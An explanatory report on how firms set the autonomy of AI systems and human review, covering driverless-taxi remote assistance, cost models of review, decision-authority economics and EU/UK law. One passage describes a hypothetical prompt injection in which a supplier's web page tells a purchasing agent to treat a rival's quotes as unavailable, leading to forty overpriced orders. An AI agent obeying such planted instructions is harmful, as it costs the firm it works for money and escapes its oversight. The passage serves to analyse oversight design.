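Suppose a removal van blocks a narrow street, and the only way past is across a line that cars may not normally cross. The companies' letters describe roughly this sequence:

1. The software detects that it is unsure what to do. It slows down or stops, and sends a request for help with a view of the scene.
2. The company's system passes the request to a free employee or contractor. At Waymo, that person must have a certificate for the type of request.
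3. The remote worker answers a question, approves the car's own plan or suggests another path.
4. The software checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, waits or rejects it. In one Waymo example, the car delayed a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
5. If the car still can't continue, the company may send a crew to the street. At Tesla, a remote employee may first drive the car out of the way.

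If the connection fails, the software is supposed to find a safe place to stop by itself.

A driverless taxi makes nearly all its driving decisions itself and refers confusing situations to remote staff. Waymo's cars also request help when they could safely continue without it, and the company says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The number of requests would therefore exaggerate how much the cars need people. Senator Edward J. Markey also asked how often human input changed a car's plan, a figure that would not have this problem. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office. Waymo said that competitors could learn too much from the figures.

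Motional, another driverless taxi developer, came closest to an answer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions helped a car get around an unusual stationary obstacle, and by early 2026 the share was about 6%. These shares don't show how much help the cars need overall. Total sessions per mile would have fallen by 89% if other kinds of session stayed equally common, but risen fifteenfold if obstacle sessions did. A large fall is more likely, since Motional says its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, but the company would have to publish sessions per mile to prove it.

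### Advice and remote driving

Remote staff can advise the software, which still makes the driving decisions, or they can drive the car themselves from a distance. Waymo, Zoox and Motional say their staff only advise, and Aurora says the same about its trucks.

Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely once they have tried everything else. The car must be stationary to start with, and the employee can drive it at up to 10 mph if the software grants access. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or its own field staff.

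Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. In February, Waymo said nobody had used this tool outside training.

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. A car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver whose picture is that old may hit something before seeing it happen. Markey's office cites research suggesting that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous, and criticises Waymo because its signals take 250 milliseconds to reach agents in the Philippines, compared with 150 in the United States. The extra tenth of a second seems unimportant when an agent takes several seconds to answer and the software keeps driving in the meantime. Tesla gave no figure for its delay, although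 it has the greatest need to publish one.

The more serious risk is that the advice may be wrong. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. But Markey's office reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

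Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain this, with the roles from the refund example reversed. The software is the boss, because it has the right to refuse, and the remote agent is the subordinate. But the software requests help when it lacks information, and an uninformed boss usually does best to accept what the subordinate proposes. The software can check a path for obstacles, but that check may not prevent the car from illegally passing a stopped school bus, because the road beside the bus may be clear. The agent then has real authority over whether the car obeys the law, even though the software does the driving.

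In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote operations. The auditors confirmed that the work met an industry definition of remote assistance and was not remote driving. This finding supports Waymo's account of who controls the car, but not its claim that the software will catch bad advice.

### How many cars per person

Waymo's *Advice not control* reports that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The agents wait for requests and don't watch any particular car. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described them as "overseeing" the cars, which wrongly suggests a human on the loop.

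The ratio of cars to remote staff depends heavily on what we count. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week. At an average of 20 mph, that is 200,000 hours of driving, so about 1,190 cars would be moving at a typical moment. Covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week each, so keeping 70 agents on duty would take at least 294 people.

| What the ratio compares | Cars per agent |
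|---|---|
| Whole fleet and agents on duty | 43 |
| Cars on the move and agents on duty | 17 |
| Whole fleet and all agents employed | 10 |

None of these ratios includes the crews who go out to stranded cars or the people who clean, charge and repair the fleet. Waymo says its remote agents are a relatively small part of the staff who support the cars. If it had 200 other support workers in each of the six cities it then served, there would be about two cars for every support worker.

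The ratio also can't show how often the cars need advice. Seventy agents on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week, which left 106 seconds of agent time per ride. If an answer takes 20 seconds, the agents could have helped up to an average of five times per ride, or they could have spent most of their shifts waiting for requests.

Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. At 43 cars per agent, that fleet would need about 467 agents on duty, but Waymo expects to need fewer because requests per mile have been falling. At Zoox, the number of available staff can directly limit the service. When its remote staff are too busy, the company may bring in more, transfer work to another centre or take some taxis out of service.

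### Permits that widen and narrow

One NZ decides for itself when an agent is ready for more customers, but a taxi company needs permission from a regulator, and in California from two. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a car may drive without a person inside, and issues separate permits for testing and regular service. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers.

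The DMV approved Waymo's latest expansion in 2025, and the commission followed in August 2026, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. The new areas include the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California. Waymo said it would still open them gradually, starting with preparations in San Diego.

Nevada also limits the number of cars. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) allowed Tesla up to 5,000 driverless cars in the Las Vegas area in the first year of its permit and Waymo up to 1,000. Both need separate permission to serve the airport. The limits don't match the companies' experience. Tesla's fleet had driven about a million miles unsupervised and Waymo was some 200 million miles ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. The limits may reflect what each company asked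 for.

A company can lose its permission to run driverless cars after a single incident. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

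Pulling over is normally the cautious choice, and companies still rely on it when something goes wrong. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after they detect a collision, whether or not a remote worker has confirmed the collision. Cruise's crash showed that pulling over can do harm if the software misjudges what has happened.

In November 2026 the DMV took a narrower step against Waymo and banned its driverless cars from freeways. The ban covers both its testing permit and its permit for regular service, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), but its cars can still use other roads. Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that similar incidents had continued despite earlier corrections. Another Waymo car tried to pass police officers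 who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there was no collision on Highway 101 and nobody was hurt there.

Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had allowed them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

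California's regulators have a lot of power over Waymo because the state probably accounts for around 70% of its rides. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to the commission's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the company's total at more than half a million paid rides a week.

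More remote staff might not have kept the cars out of the construction zone, because a car that doesn't detect a problem won't send a request for help. In July 2026, for example, Zoox recalled its driving software because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to a federal recall notice, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026). A safety driver in the car would see the smoke through the windscreen.

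### Why crash rates don't settle which supervision is safer

Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Although Waymo did the calculation itself, the figure is good evidence that the service as a whole is safer than ordinary driving, but not that remote advice works better than a safety driver or remote driving. Waymo says its remote agents don't help cars avoid collisions in real time, so the software probably accounts for much more of the low crash rate than they do.

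Empty cars may explain some of the difference. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, whereas a car with a human driver always has someone inside who could be injured. Even if Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, they would probably injure fewer people per mile.

Tesla's cars have driven too few miles without supervision for a useful comparison of their serious crash rate with that of human drivers. If human drivers had one serious crash every 5 million miles on average, a fleet of them would have an 82% chance of covering a million miles without one.

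Companies tend to keep a person in the car where the software is new, the roads are difficult or the permit requires it. A fleet with safety drivers could therefore crash more often than one without, even if those drivers prevented many crashes. The mix of roads also affects crash rates. Waymo's rate may change after November because its cars have left the freeways, even if its remote staffing stays the same.

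Companies may also count crashes differently. In a letter about the driver-assistance system in Tesla's ordinary cars, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether federal regulators have examined the five-second window Tesla uses for its safety statistics. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, only the federal window covers it.

A fairer test would compare the same cars, running the same software on the same streets, before and after a company removes the safety driver. Individual crash reports could also help. Waymo and Zoox don't ask the federal regulator to keep their written accounts of crashes confidential, and Zoox says its reports would include any part remote staff played.

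## What explains the differences between firms

The six cases differ in many ways at once, including how serious an error would be and how much time there is for review. The table shows the usual arrangement in each case, although some firms do things differently.

| Case and task | Usual autonomy level | Form of oversight | Error cost | Can the firm reverse an error? | Ease of checking | Main legal constraint |
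|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service: answering questions, small refunds | Acts alone on simple requests | Escalation to staff, monitoring | Usually small | Usually | Easy if records are good | General consumer and data protection law |
| UK finance: helping staff, applying set rules | Recommends, or acts within rules | Approval of payments and customer outcomes | Small for drafts, large for payments | Drafts yes, payments often not | Harder when a supplier owns the model | A named manager answers for the decision |
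| Software: writing and releasing code | Runs commands alone, needs approval to release | Code review, automated tests | From trivial to a long outage | Code yes, deleted data often not | Easy where good tests exist | Few specific rules |
| Content moderation: removing posts | Often acts alone, though labels are unreliable | Appeals, sample checks | Small per post, larger per account | Yes, but late | Easy for known copies, hard for context | Reasons and appeals under the DSA |
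| Insurance: claims and treatment requests | Approves alone, rarely denies alone | Clinicians decide denials | Money for the insurer, health for the patient | Sometimes, on appeal | Slow, because someone must read the file | Some states reserve denials for clinicians |
| Driverless taxis: driving | Acts alone | Remote advice on request | Up to injury or death | No | Impossible in the time available | Permits for places and road types |

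The harm an error could cause can't explain this pattern alone. A driverless taxi's mistakes can kill, yet nobody reviews its driving decisions, while UK financial firms keep people in charge of payments, where an error would do far less harm. A firm also has to consider how many errors a reviewer would catch and what the review would cost.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of an AI system's decisions that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches. *L* is the loss from each error that takes effect, and *c* is the cost of one review, including the delay it causes. An average review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

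$$p\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose a bank's agent gets 2% of compensation payments wrong, and reviewing each payment costs £3. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, review saves money when the average error costs more than £300. If the reviewer catches only a tenth, the threshold is £1,500.

Reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. If they wrongly change a share *w* of the correct decisions, at a loss of *M* each time, the condition becomes

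$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,w\,M$$

Even a small *w*, the share of correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly changes, matters because most decisions are correct. If 200 of 10,000 payment decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors fixes 100. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, that adds 98 new errors.

| Average loss per AI error above which review pays | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 10% |
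|---|---|---|
| No wrong overrides | £300 | £1,500 |
| 1% wrong overrides, costing £100 each | £398 | £1,990 |
| 1% wrong overrides, each as costly as an AI error | £15,000 | Never |

A bank seldom knows *p* or *d*, but it needs only their product, the share of all decisions that reviewers rightly correct. If each error costs £300 and each review costs £3, reviewers must rightly correct more than 1% of payments for the review to save more than it costs. At a lower rate, the current review costs more than it saves, but the agent may still be inaccurate. Reviewers may be approving everything unread, in which case the bank might do better to improve the review than to drop it.

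The simple rule also treats each error as separate, although one fault in an AI system can affect thousands of decisions. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page might have placed only one bad order.

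Their model adds this spread of errors. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action and *k* the strength of the spread, the average cost per action is

$$T(a) = c\,(1-a) + h\,a\,(1+k\,a)$$

Without any spread (*k* = 0), a firm should review everything if *h* is greater than *c* and nothing if it is smaller. With spread, partial review can be cheapest, and the best unreviewed share is

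$$a^* = \frac{c-h}{2kh}$$

whenever that lies between 0 and 1. With *k* at 1.5, a review cost of £3 and an error rate of 2%, the bank should leave 78% of payments unreviewed if an error costs £45, but only 8% if it costs £120. Above £150 it should review them all.

The £150 is lower than the earlier £300 because this model assumes that reviewers catch every error. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters in a real deployment. The result is still a reason to check samples, because when many errors share one cause, finding the first lets the firm prevent the rest. A daily look at a few orders could therefore save far more than the cost of the errors in those orders.

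### How authority changes effort

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on effort, and people work harder on decisions when their effort makes a difference. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm that can give the final decision to an employee or to an AI system.

Take a hiring manager who can investigate applicants, at some personal effort, and learns which would be best with probability *e*. The AI learns this with probability *E*, without effort. An informed AI picks the applicant who is best for the firm, worth *B* to the firm and *βb* to the manager. An informed manager prefers someone worth *b* to the manager but only *αB* to the firm. Whichever of them has authority accepts the other's proposal when it has no information of its own. The firm's expected payoff is therefore

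$$u_{\text{manager decides}} = e\,\alpha B + (1-e)\,E\,B$$

$$u_{\text{AI decides}} = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

Managers choose how hard to investigate by weighing the burden of a little more effort, *g′(e)*, against its benefit. That benefit is (1 − *Eβ*)*b* if the manager has authority and (1 − *E*)*b* if the AI does. The second is never larger, since *β* is at most 1. Managers therefore investigate less when the AI has authority, because their findings then matter only if the AI finds nothing. They also investigate less as the AI improves, whoever has authority.

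This can make it worthwhile to leave a decision with the less reliable party. In one example, *b* is 1, *α* is 0.8, *β* is 0.5, the cost of effort is *e*²/2, and the AI finds the best applicant 60% of the time. The manager then investigates successfully 70% of the time with authority and 40% without it. The firm earns 0.740*B* if the manager decides and 0.728*B* if the AI does. If the manager still succeeded 70% of the time without authority, the firm would earn 0.824*B* by letting the AI decide. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the firm does slightly better by letting it decide (0.772*B* against 0.765*B*).

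In the same example, the firm would earn 0.8*B* without AI, because the manager would investigate every applicant fully. An AI with authority has to succeed more than 75% of the time for the firm to earn more than that. The example makes the extreme assumption that an unaided manager is never wrong, but even without it, a moderately good AI can leave a firm worse off if people reduce their effort too much.

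Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI that a firm might choose:

- Replacement AI has authority, and the firm makes it as good as possible.
- Augmentation AI advises a person who decides, and improving it helps the firm.
- Unreliable AI has authority, but the firm deliberately keeps it below its best so that people stay alert.
- Antagonistic AI advises a person who decides, and proposes things that this person dislikes.

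A firm might choose the antagonistic kind because, as Athey explained to Miller (2020), people have more reason to make an effort if they dislike what will happen when they don't. For example, a biased hiring manager who dislikes an unbiased AI's shortlist might read every application to find grounds for another choice. None of the companies in the six cases appears to have made its AI worse for this reason. Adding some test cases with known errors to reviewers' queues is a less wasteful way to keep them alert.

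The model's main lesson for the six cases is that authority motivates employees less when *b*, their personal stake in the choice, is small. Authority motivates a hiring manager who will work with the new hire. It gives much less motivation to a doctor who signs insurance denials in batches and never meets the patients, or to a paid tester approving commands on a computer that holds none of the tester's own work. If *b* is near zero, the person makes little effort with or without authority, so a firm can't expect good review just from giving someone the right to say no.

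Falling effort can also make review lose its value faster than the AI improves. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and the catch rate therefore drops from 50% to 20%, the threshold rises tenfold, from £300 to £3,000, although the error rate has fallen only by a factor of four.

### Error cost and speed

Industries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which cause matters most. Comparisons within one company or industry are more useful because fewer other things differ.

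Health insurers use AI much more to approve treatment than to deny it. Both decisions rely on the same files and medical rules, so neither data quality nor experience with the technology can easily explain the difference. A wrong approval costs the insurer the price of a treatment, whereas a wrong denial can lead to a lawsuit, regulatory action or bad publicity. This supports the explanation that firms give AI less autonomy when its errors have worse consequences, but only for consequences that the insurer itself bears.

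Speed explains some choices that error cost can't, such as automating life insurance applications and, at One NZ, customer questions. In both tasks a customer is waiting, so the cost of delay is part of *c* in the review rule. If one applicant in 100 goes to a competitor because of the wait for a reviewer, and an applicant is worth £500 in profit, the delay adds £5 to the £3 cost of the review and raises the threshold from £300 to £800.

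If a self-driving taxi had to wait for approval before braking, the delay would cause crashes. The companies therefore try to lower *p*, the probability of an error, by testing the software and limiting where the cars may drive. The cars' high autonomy doesn't mean that the companies think errors are minor.

### Task complexity and ease of checking

Easy checking can lead a firm to give its AI system more autonomy or less. If a person can check an answer quickly, *c* falls and *d* rises, so review is more likely to be worthwhile. But software can often check the same answer, so no person is needed. That is why some companies let coding agents release changes with only automated tests as a check, while developers of other agents limited their autonomy because errors in insurance paperwork may stay hidden for months. Autonomy seems to rise when software can do the checking, and approval gates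 make most sense when a person can check well but software can't.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports an experiment on how managers think about this. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 11,748 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy between June and August 2026, and 1,435 eligible firms replied. Each firm received one of two scenarios at random, both describing a lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. In one, the tasks were standardised, such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. In the other, they required judgment and knowledge of the context, such as individual recommendations or complicated enquiries.

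| Question, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Average for standardised tasks | Effect of complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to use AI instead of hiring? | 3.21 | −0.54 |
| How important is it that a person critically reviews the AI's results? | 4.32 | +0.15 |

Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, the difference in answers almost certainly comes from the task description. The effect on review looks small partly because the managers' answers had little room to rise. The rise of 0.15 for review is about a fifth of the distance from 4.32 to 5, and the fall of 0.54 for hiring is about a quarter of the distance from 3.21 to 1. Complexity may therefore matter about as much for review as for hiring.

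Managers rated the importance of human review at 4.32 out of 5 even for data maintenance, although companies in the six cases let AI settle far more consequential matters alone. The rating may be high because the question described a hypothetical task and didn't mention the price of a review or the delay it would cause. The answers show how complexity changes what managers say they want, but they are much weaker evidence of what managers would pay for.

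### What the law requires

Law has the most direct effect on driverless taxis. When California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, the company stopped using them there, regardless of its own view of the risk. In the other cases, the law mostly limits certain decisions or holds someone responsible for them.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions, such as an automatic refusal of credit, that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions if a contract requires the decision, another law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

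EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and criticises a European Commission proposal to change that. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states dropped the proposed change.

The UK has gone further, replacing Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A UK bank can therefore automate some decisions more easily than an EU bank. Comparing similar UK and EU firms before and after that date would be a good test of how much Article 22 held firms back.

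Both systems depend on what counts as human involvement. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which made the UK change, defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses the same test. The ICO wrote in a draft impact assessment that firms apply meaningful involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026). Nominal review should fail this test, because a doctor or bank employee who approves each case in a second or two has hardly any influence on the outcome.

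Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

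Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight suited to a system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in, may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

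These rules don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
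| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Article 14 can therefore explain current differences between firms only where some have prepared early. GDPR's Article 22 has been in effect for eight years, but it applies equally to platforms whose reported automation ranges from none to over 90%. Law also can't be the only reason American insurers keep people in charge of denials, since most of the state laws came after the practice.

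### Data and experience

The clearest comparison on data quality comes from the logistics group in IMA India's interviews. It uses many more agents in surface transport, where its records are uniform, than in freight forwarding. Poor records raise *p* and slow review. But this is one company's account of itself, and customs rules also make freight forwarding harder.

Experience should matter because it gives a firm evidence about its AI system's error rate, and the firm needs more evidence when the stakes are higher. If a review costs £3 and an error loses £300, review costs more than it saves once reviewers correct fewer than 1% of decisions. After reviewing 300 decisions in a row without correcting any, the firm can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If an error loses £30,000, the rate has to be below 0.01%, and the firm would need about 30,000 such decisions. A firm could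 review 300 decisions in a day, but reviewing 30,000 could take years. This may be why AI systems quickly gain autonomy over small refunds but not over large payments.

The evidence on whether experience leads firms to give AI more autonomy is mixed. Experienced users of Claude Code gave it more freedom, though perhaps not because of their experience. In VentureBeat's surveys, companies became more hesitant during 2026 about releasing code without human review, even as they gained experience. Among the German firms, those that used more kinds of AI rated human review as slightly more important, by 0.06 points for each additional kind. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't fit the idea that firms simply stop wanting oversight as they get used to the technology. Experience can also reveal errors that a firm hadn't expected.

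### Size, age and competition

Large firms can spread the cost of good monitoring over more decisions. A monitoring system that costs £100,000 a year adds 20p to each decision for a firm that makes 500,000 a year, but £20 for a firm that makes 5,000. If paying a clerk to review each decision costs £3, the larger firm would probably build the system and let its AI act alone, while the smaller one would keep using clerks.

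*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) develops a similar argument about the cost of AI. In its model, a firm gives each task to whichever worker or AI system is cheapest after allowing for risk. For AI, the risks are unreliable results, rule breaches and reputational damage. The fixed cost of developing an AI system matters less as the firm uses it more. The model also helps explain why one company has several autonomy levels. Each task normally goes entirely to the cheaper option, but costs and risks vary by task, so the company uses both people and AI. The paper has no data on real firms, and it treats a person and an AI system mainly as alternatives, so it leaves out most of the review arrangements in the six cases.

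There is little evidence on whether a firm's size affects how much autonomy it gives AI. In the German experiment, task complexity had a similar effect in small and large firms, but this doesn't show that both give AI the same amount of autonomy. The surveys that found high autonomy mostly covered large companies and had no small ones to compare them with.

Younger companies such as Klarna and Lemonade automate a lot, and financial technology firms seem to be ahead of established banks. Age may matter mainly because younger firms have newer systems and better-organised data. But One NZ is an established company, and its AI agents resolve most of the questions customers ask in its app.

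Competition is the hardest cause to test. It can make delays more damaging, as in the example of the applicant who goes elsewhere, and it pressures firms to cut staff. Klarna's chief executive admitted that the company had given too much weight to cost in its customer service. But no source on the six cases compares firms facing strong competition with firms facing weak competition, and companies rarely say that they dropped a check because of a rival.

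A supplier's default setting can matter as much as any of these causes. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, many of its customers' agents immediately gained autonomy, even though the customers had the same data, the same competitors and as much to lose from errors as before.

The best-supported causes are speed, law and how much of the losses from errors the firm bears, because each is backed by at least one comparison in which little else changed. Data quality is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it comes largely from one company, and the evidence on experience is conflicting. The case for size, age and competition currently rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

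### Whether review improves decisions

All of this assumes that a reviewer improves decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but let them choose a lower-rated applicant.

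The ratings helped predict how long employees would stay. Allowing for differences between places and periods, employees hired after the companies introduced the test stayed substantially longer than those hired without it. Among employees who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These differences are meaningful in jobs where the median employee left after 99 days, often after weeks of paid training.

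The researchers then looked at overrides, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, in data covering 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. Managers who overrode the test more often hired people who left sooner. Their hires should have been better if managers overrode the test only when they knew something it had missed. Where the researchers could measure output per hour, they found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

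The study was observational, and two weaknesses could make overrides look more harmful than they were. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overridden the test. Some managers may also have had unusually weak green applicants, although the researchers adjusted for the ratings in each pool. The result concerns managers who override often, so it doesn't show that every override was a mistake. A company might gain more by asking managers to record their reasons and comparing the results than by forbidding overrides.

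The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment intervened too little (a low *d* in the review rule), whereas the hiring managers intervened too much or in the wrong cases (a high *w*). A firm that tries to raise *d* by telling reviewers to reject more may end up with a high *w*.

A firm could test whether its reviewers help by randomly sending some low-risk AI decisions to a reviewer and letting others take effect directly. Experts would then judge the final outcomes of both groups without knowing which decisions had been reviewed. Counting overrides can't show whether reviewers help, because the count doesn't show how many overrides were right.

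### Accountability, appeals and learning

A person can be accountable for an AI system's decisions without anyone approving each one. Supporters of human review can argue that it provides accountability as well as catching errors, because someone has to answer for a decision and a UK bank can't name software as the responsible manager. But a manager can answer for the system's limits, tests and monitoring, much as managers answer for employees whose letters nobody else reads. Requiring approval of each case can even weaken accountability if the firm blames an employee who had three seconds to decide from a two-line summary.

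A right of appeal is a stronger reason to involve people. A patient may have information that was never in the file, and a person can listen to an argument the software couldn't consider. Reviewing only disputed cases also costs less than reviewing every case. However, appeals do little for people who don't know they can appeal or can't wait for the result. Patients challenge only a small share of Medicare Advantage denials, which shows that appeals can't replace careful decisions at the start.

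Review also helps a firm learn how often its AI is wrong, but reviewing a random sample can do this much more cheaply than reviewing every case. If a bank makes 100,000 payments a month, reviewing them all at £3 each costs £300,000. Reviewing 400 costs £1,200 and would estimate a 2% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The sample has to be random, since reviewing only the cases that the AI flags as doubtful would miss mistakes in the cases it doesn't flag. The reviewers also have to be careful, because errors they miss will make the estimate too low.

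Employees also learn from this work, and sampling is a poor substitute for that experience. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced staff if AI takes over the tasks beginners used to learn on. In their survey, 31% of firms that need entry-level staff expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years, while about 6% expected an increase. A firm that saves money this way today could have fewer people in ten years who can recognise a bad decision. That loss isn't included in *c*, so the rule understates the harm of dropping review.

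### When the rule fails

The rule works best for frequent, similar decisions whose results the firm can observe. It gives little guidance on very rare disasters. If an error would cost £1 billion, it matters a great deal whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion, but the firm usually has no data that could distinguish the two.

People outside the firm can also change the error rate. For example, dishonest customers can learn which claims an insurer doesn't read. The insurer can reduce this problem by reading a random share of small claims.

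The most serious failure occurs when someone other than the firm bears the loss from an AI's error. Suppose that a wrong decision costs a customer £2,000, the AI is wrong 2% of the time and a careful reviewer catches half of the errors. Each review prevents an average loss of £20 and costs £3, so it benefits the firm and its customers taken together. But if only a tenth of the loss reaches the firm, through compensation or lost business, each review saves the firm only £2, so the firm saves money by dropping reviews. The firm may even gain from some errors, such as wrongly denying a treatment.

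Darapaneni and colleagues discuss the usual remedies of making the firm liable for the harm or regulating what it may do. Liability would bring the firm's calculation closer to the customer's, but only if someone can trace the harm to a decision, which requires records of what information the system used, what it recommended, who approved it and what happened next. A law can also require human involvement regardless of cost, as Article 22 does for some decisions.

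However, requiring a review doesn't give the firm a reason to do it well. In the example, careful reading costs the firm £3 and saves it £2, while a signature on an unread file costs a few pence. If the law accepts either, the firm loses less by having the file signed unread.
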